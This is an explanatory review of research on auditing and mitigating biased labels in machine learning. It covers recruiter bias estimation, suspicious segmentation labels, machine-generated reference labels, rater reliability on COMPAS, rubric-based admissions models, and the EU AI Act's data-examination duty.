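Dong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model's true positive rate in each group is the recruiter's rate multiplied by a factor c. If c is 1, the method gives the size of the recruiter's bias. If c has another value but is the same for all recruiters and both groups, the method still ranks recruiters correctly by bias.

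The proof makes the strong assumption that once the recruiter's decision is known, the model's prediction adds no information about the panel's verdict. Wang and colleagues' faulty correction for fairness constraints relied on the same assumption. Dong and colleagues derive it from the condition that the model has the right mathematical form, but that condition doesn't guarantee the assumption holds if the recruiter's decisions are partly random. In the next table, the invented recruiter is inconsistent, and the applicants' files show clearly who is qualified.

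| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants the recruiter accepts | 30 | 40 |
| Unqualified applicants the recruiter accepts | 5 | 10 |
| Recruiter's true positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| Qualified applicants the model accepts | 35 | 50 |
| Model's true positive rate | 70% | 100% |

The model correctly learns that this recruiter prefers qualified people, so it ranks them first. It accepts as many people as the recruiter did (35 women and 50 men), but all of them are qualified. The estimated gap is therefore 30 points, but the real gap is 20. The method should work better for recruiters whose decisions follow predictably from the files.

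The method also requires the panel's applicants and each recruiter's applicants to come from the same population. A panel that reviewed only shortlisted people would break this condition. Unlike models that estimate a true label from the raters' own votes, the method can detect a bias that all the recruiters share, but not if the panel shares it too.

*A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers’ Biases*, an earlier version of this work by Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, tested the method on simulated raters using four datasets, on income, credit card defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions. Some raters applied a stricter cut-off to one group, while others ranked people wrongly within a group. With 400 expert labels for each group, the method ranked raters by bias at least as well as selection rates did. The 2024 version compares the method with more alternatives,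 including methods for finding wrong labels, and again reports better or about equal results.

Four hundred labels can give an imprecise estimate of the gap between two groups' true positive rates. In one of the simulated settings, only 20% of people were positive, which leaves 80 per group for calculating the rate. If the model's rates are 95% for one group and 80% for the other, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, even if the model imitates the recruiter perfectly. Comparing recruiters is easier because all the models judge the same people, so some of the error cancels out.

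### Suspicious labels in images

Sometimes an auditor has no expert labels. In medical imaging, raters often trace the outline of a structure, such as a skin lesion, and the label records which pixels lie inside it. Segmentation programs learn to draw such outlines. If raters trace lesions too tightly on patients with dark skin, a program trained on their outlines may miss the edges of such patients' lesions.

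*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors using only the images and their existing labels. It adapts confident learning, which treats a label as suspect when a model confidently predicts a different one. The images are divided into five parts, and the labels in each part are predicted by a model trained on the other four, so no label is checked against a model trained on it.

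Each label has its own confidence cut-off. For "inside", it is the model's average probability of "inside" across all pixels that the raters labelled "inside". If that average is 85%, a pixel that the raters labelled "outside" counts as a suspected error when the model gives it a 92% chance of being inside, but not when the model gives it a 70% chance.

Two measures summarise the suspected errors in an image:

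- suspected error rate = (X + D) / U
- direction = (X − D) / U

X is the number of suspicious pixels the rater placed inside the outline, D is the number the rater left out, and U is the number of pixels either the rater or the model placed inside. If U is 1,000, X is 20 and D is 100, the suspected error rate is 12% and the direction is −8%, which suggests the rater traced too tightly. Averaging over the images in each target group shows whether suspected errors are concentrated in one group.

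Parikh and colleagues tested the measures on 30,000 photographs of faces. They kept the men's labels unchanged and shrank the outlines for some of the women. The suspected error rate for men stayed around 3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no outlines shrunk to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk. With half shrunk, the direction measure was −6.1%, correctly indicating that the outlines were too tight.

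When all the women's outlines had shrunk, however, the direction measure weakened to −2.9% and the errors looked less concentrated among women, presumably because the model had learned the shrunken outlines as normal for women's faces. The audit therefore works best for moderate bias and becomes less sensitive when a whole group's labels are wrong in the same way.

The usual check, comparing the model's outlines with the given labels, was worse. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women appeared to fall from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but measured against the original outlines it rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

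The audit was less informative about naturally occurring differences in labelling. In cell images with two real labelling styles, which differed on only about 4% of pixels, the suspected error rate barely changed when the looser style replaced the tighter one in one group. In skin-lesion photographs, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered any labels. Raters may have traced lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder for the model to outline. Parikh and colleagues accept that the audit can't distinguish these explanations without verified labels.

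They also propose a correction, a program that learns a labelling style for each group and then applies the cleaner group's style to everyone. When half of the women's outlines had shrunk, the program reduced the real gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, compared with 5.7 under an equalized-odds constraint. When all of the women's outlines had shrunk, it reduced the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. But someone has to decide which group has the cleaner labels, and if every group's labels are biased, the program will apply one group's bias to everyone.

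### When a machine supplies the reference labels

Having experts outline anatomy in medical scans is expensive, so many datasets add outlines drawn by a program. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) found that the added outlines can change the result of a fairness audit. The study used a public collection of about 1,250 neck scans from Duke University. Experts had outlined the vertebrae and discs in about 40% of the scans, and a model trained on their outlines had outlined the rest.

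Juni and colleagues trained their own model on both kinds of label and applied it to 76 new scans with expert outlines. These scans had no machine labels, so the researchers made some with a second model, trained only on expert labels to imitate the dataset creators' method. They then scored the first model's predictions against each set of labels and ran 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age.

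The scores are Dice scores, which are twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. On the scale used here, 100 is a perfect match.

| | Scored against expert labels | Scored against machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Significant results | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
| Gap between best and worst age groups | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard deviation within groups | 5.8 points | 1.4 points |
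| p-value for age, after correction for 63 tests | 0.27 | 0.026 |

The predictions were identical in both columns. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they tended to make the same mistakes, which were counted as correct when scored against the machine labels. All 11 significant results concerned age, with the oldest patients' scans scoring worst, although the age gap was smaller than with expert labels. Juni and colleagues explain that scores within each group varied much less, which made a tiny trend look statistically certain, an effect they call false confidence.

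The published figures only partly support this explanation. The age gap shrank about as much as the variation did, from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.43. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so reducing the spread without changing the order would not affect its result. The machine labels must have changed which scans scored higher than others, perhaps because they lacked the random variation in how experts draw.

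The rise from 0 to 11 significant results also overstates the change. The 11 results overlap heavily because they measure one age difference with several groupings and scores. The published test statistics imply that the p-value for age, before correction for 63 tests, fell from about 0.03 to 0.003. So the expert labels already gave some evidence of an age trend. Juni and colleagues think the trend is real but clinically negligible, and attribute it to the wear that makes older spines harder to outline. When they scored 228 scans against the dataset's own mixture of expert and machine labels, none of the 63 tests was significant.

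An audit should use expert labels where possible, state where its labels came from, and report the size of a gap as well as its significance. If a model scores much higher and more uniformly against machine labels than against expert ones, the machine labels are probably too similar to the model's own output to test it.

### Consistency between raters

An auditor who can't tell whether decisions are correct can still check whether two raters would reach the same decision about the same person. Careless mistakes might matter more for one target group than for another. This is a concern for risk scores such as COMPAS, because someone has to enter information about each defendant, and an error can change the prediction.

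Data on rater agreement are scarce. Räz (2024), in *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset*, cites a review of 53 publications on American risk tools, only two of which reported how well raters agreed. He found no such study of COMPAS, so he treated the records of 6,167 defendants as one rater's work and simulated a second rater by randomly altering up to 30% of the entries, such as the number of earlier offences. The simulated rater made mistakes equally often for white and non-white defendants. He then fed both versions into a simple prediction model and compared the results.

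Which group had the less consistent predictions depended on how Räz measured agreement. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The other measure, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), is 2 × agreement − 1, which is what kappa would be if chance agreement were always 50%. The table uses invented figures for 100 defendants in each group to show how the two can conflict. The differing predictions split evenly between the raters.

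| | Non-white defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions "high risk" | 42 | 13 |
| Both predictions "low risk" | 42 | 73 |
| Predictions differ | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement | 84% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Predictions for white defendants agree slightly more often, but most are "low risk", so a lot of agreement would arise by chance. They therefore look less reliable when measured by kappa and more reliable when measured by PABAK.

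Räz found the same conflict. PABAK was mostly lower for non-white defendants. Kappa did not differ consistently between the groups when the errors in numerical entries were small, but it was mostly lower for white defendants when the errors were larger. A third measure, used for risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, was almost always lower for white defendants. The PABAK result may depend partly on unrealistic errors. When Räz ruled out impossible entries, such as a negative number of offences, the PABAK gap closed as the errors grew.

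The choice of measure should depend on the question. A defendant who wonders whether another rater would have put him in a different category should care about plain agreement, and PABAK is just a rescaled version of that. Kappa is better for judging how consistently the tool separates high-risk from low-risk people within a group. Räz recommends reporting both, along with how common high-risk predictions are in each group.

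A reliability gap also isn't evidence that raters discriminate. The imaginary rater treated everyone alike, and the gap arose from differences in the groups' records, which Räz attributes to historical inequality.

### Training on a rubric

A developer who suspects that past decisions were biased, but can't measure by how much, can try to stop a model from learning the bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) does this by replacing the text of an application with scores on criteria that experts consider relevant, which restricts what the model can use.

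Their theory builds on correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers near-identical applications under different names. In one well-known American experiment, applications with names that suggested a Black applicant received significantly fewer callbacks. Isley and colleagues test a model in the same way, making a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. They define the model's bias as the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

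They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points each. For a model that predicts the altered scores as well as its inputs allow, they prove that:

bias = bias when trained on correct scores + 2b × g

Here g measures how strongly the inputs reveal gender. It is the probability that an applicant is male given the male version, minus the same probability given the female version, averaged over all applications. If the inputs reveal nothing about gender, g is zero and none of the added bias gets through.

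Isley and colleagues first trained models on ordinary text embeddings. They left out the applicants' stated gender, but g was still 91.2%. With correct scores, the bias was −0.67 points, in women's favour. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in men's favour. At b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% admitted almost no women.

The model trained on correct scores favours women, probably because the embeddings miss some relevant strengths that are more common among women, so the model uses gender as a stand-in for them. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing information, and not only biased hiring records, might explain why an experimental Amazon recruiting tool penalised the word "women's".

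Two common remedies had problems. After the researchers replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones, a model could still predict gender from the text with an AUC of 81%, so biased labels could still affect its decisions. Averaging each applicant's male and female scores guaranteed zero bias on the researchers' measure, but it removed the stand-in for women's strengths that were missing from the data, and so penalised women unfairly.

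The rubric has 396 criteria, developed with the programme's admissions staff. Of these, 335 cover academic records, 39 cover letters of recommendation, 14 cover essays and 8 cover work history. A language model scored every application on each criterion, and the researchers trained a prediction model on these scores and the biased labels. The prediction model's bias was practically zero for every value of b. It also selected more women than the other methods, and the applicants it selected had the highest original scores.

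An ordinary accuracy check would have led to choosing the wrong model. The models that used text embeddings predicted the biased labels better than the rubric model did, but the rubric model was better at predicting the original scores.

This was a favourable test, because the same admissions office helped write the rubric and produced the "correct" scores. The added bias was also unrelated to anything in a woman's application, whereas real raters may undervalue particular achievements. If women do more public service, labels biased against women can teach the model to give public service too little weight, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge, and a rubric doesn't prevent this.

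The method fails if the rubric scores are biased. For a linear model, the resulting bias in the prediction is the sum of the differences in rubric scores between the female and male versions of an application, weighted by the model's weights. If the language model rates a recommendation 0.3 points weaker when the letter says "she", and each point adds 2 points to the predicted admissions score, the prediction favours men by 0.6 points even if the labels are perfect. Isley and colleagues scored both versions of each application and found almost no such effect on the predictions.

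However, the test would miss bias already in the documents. If professors write less enthusiastic letters for equally good women, changing "she" to "he" does not make the praise any stronger. Both versions would get the same rubric score, which would accurately reflect the weaker praise, so the measured bias would be zero.

### The legal duty to examine training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Such systems include many used in hiring, university admissions and policing. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify how to examine the data.

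The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include those three. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

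The amendment also makes some audits easier, because an auditor often can't tell which target group a person belongs to without specially protected personal data, such as race or health. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.
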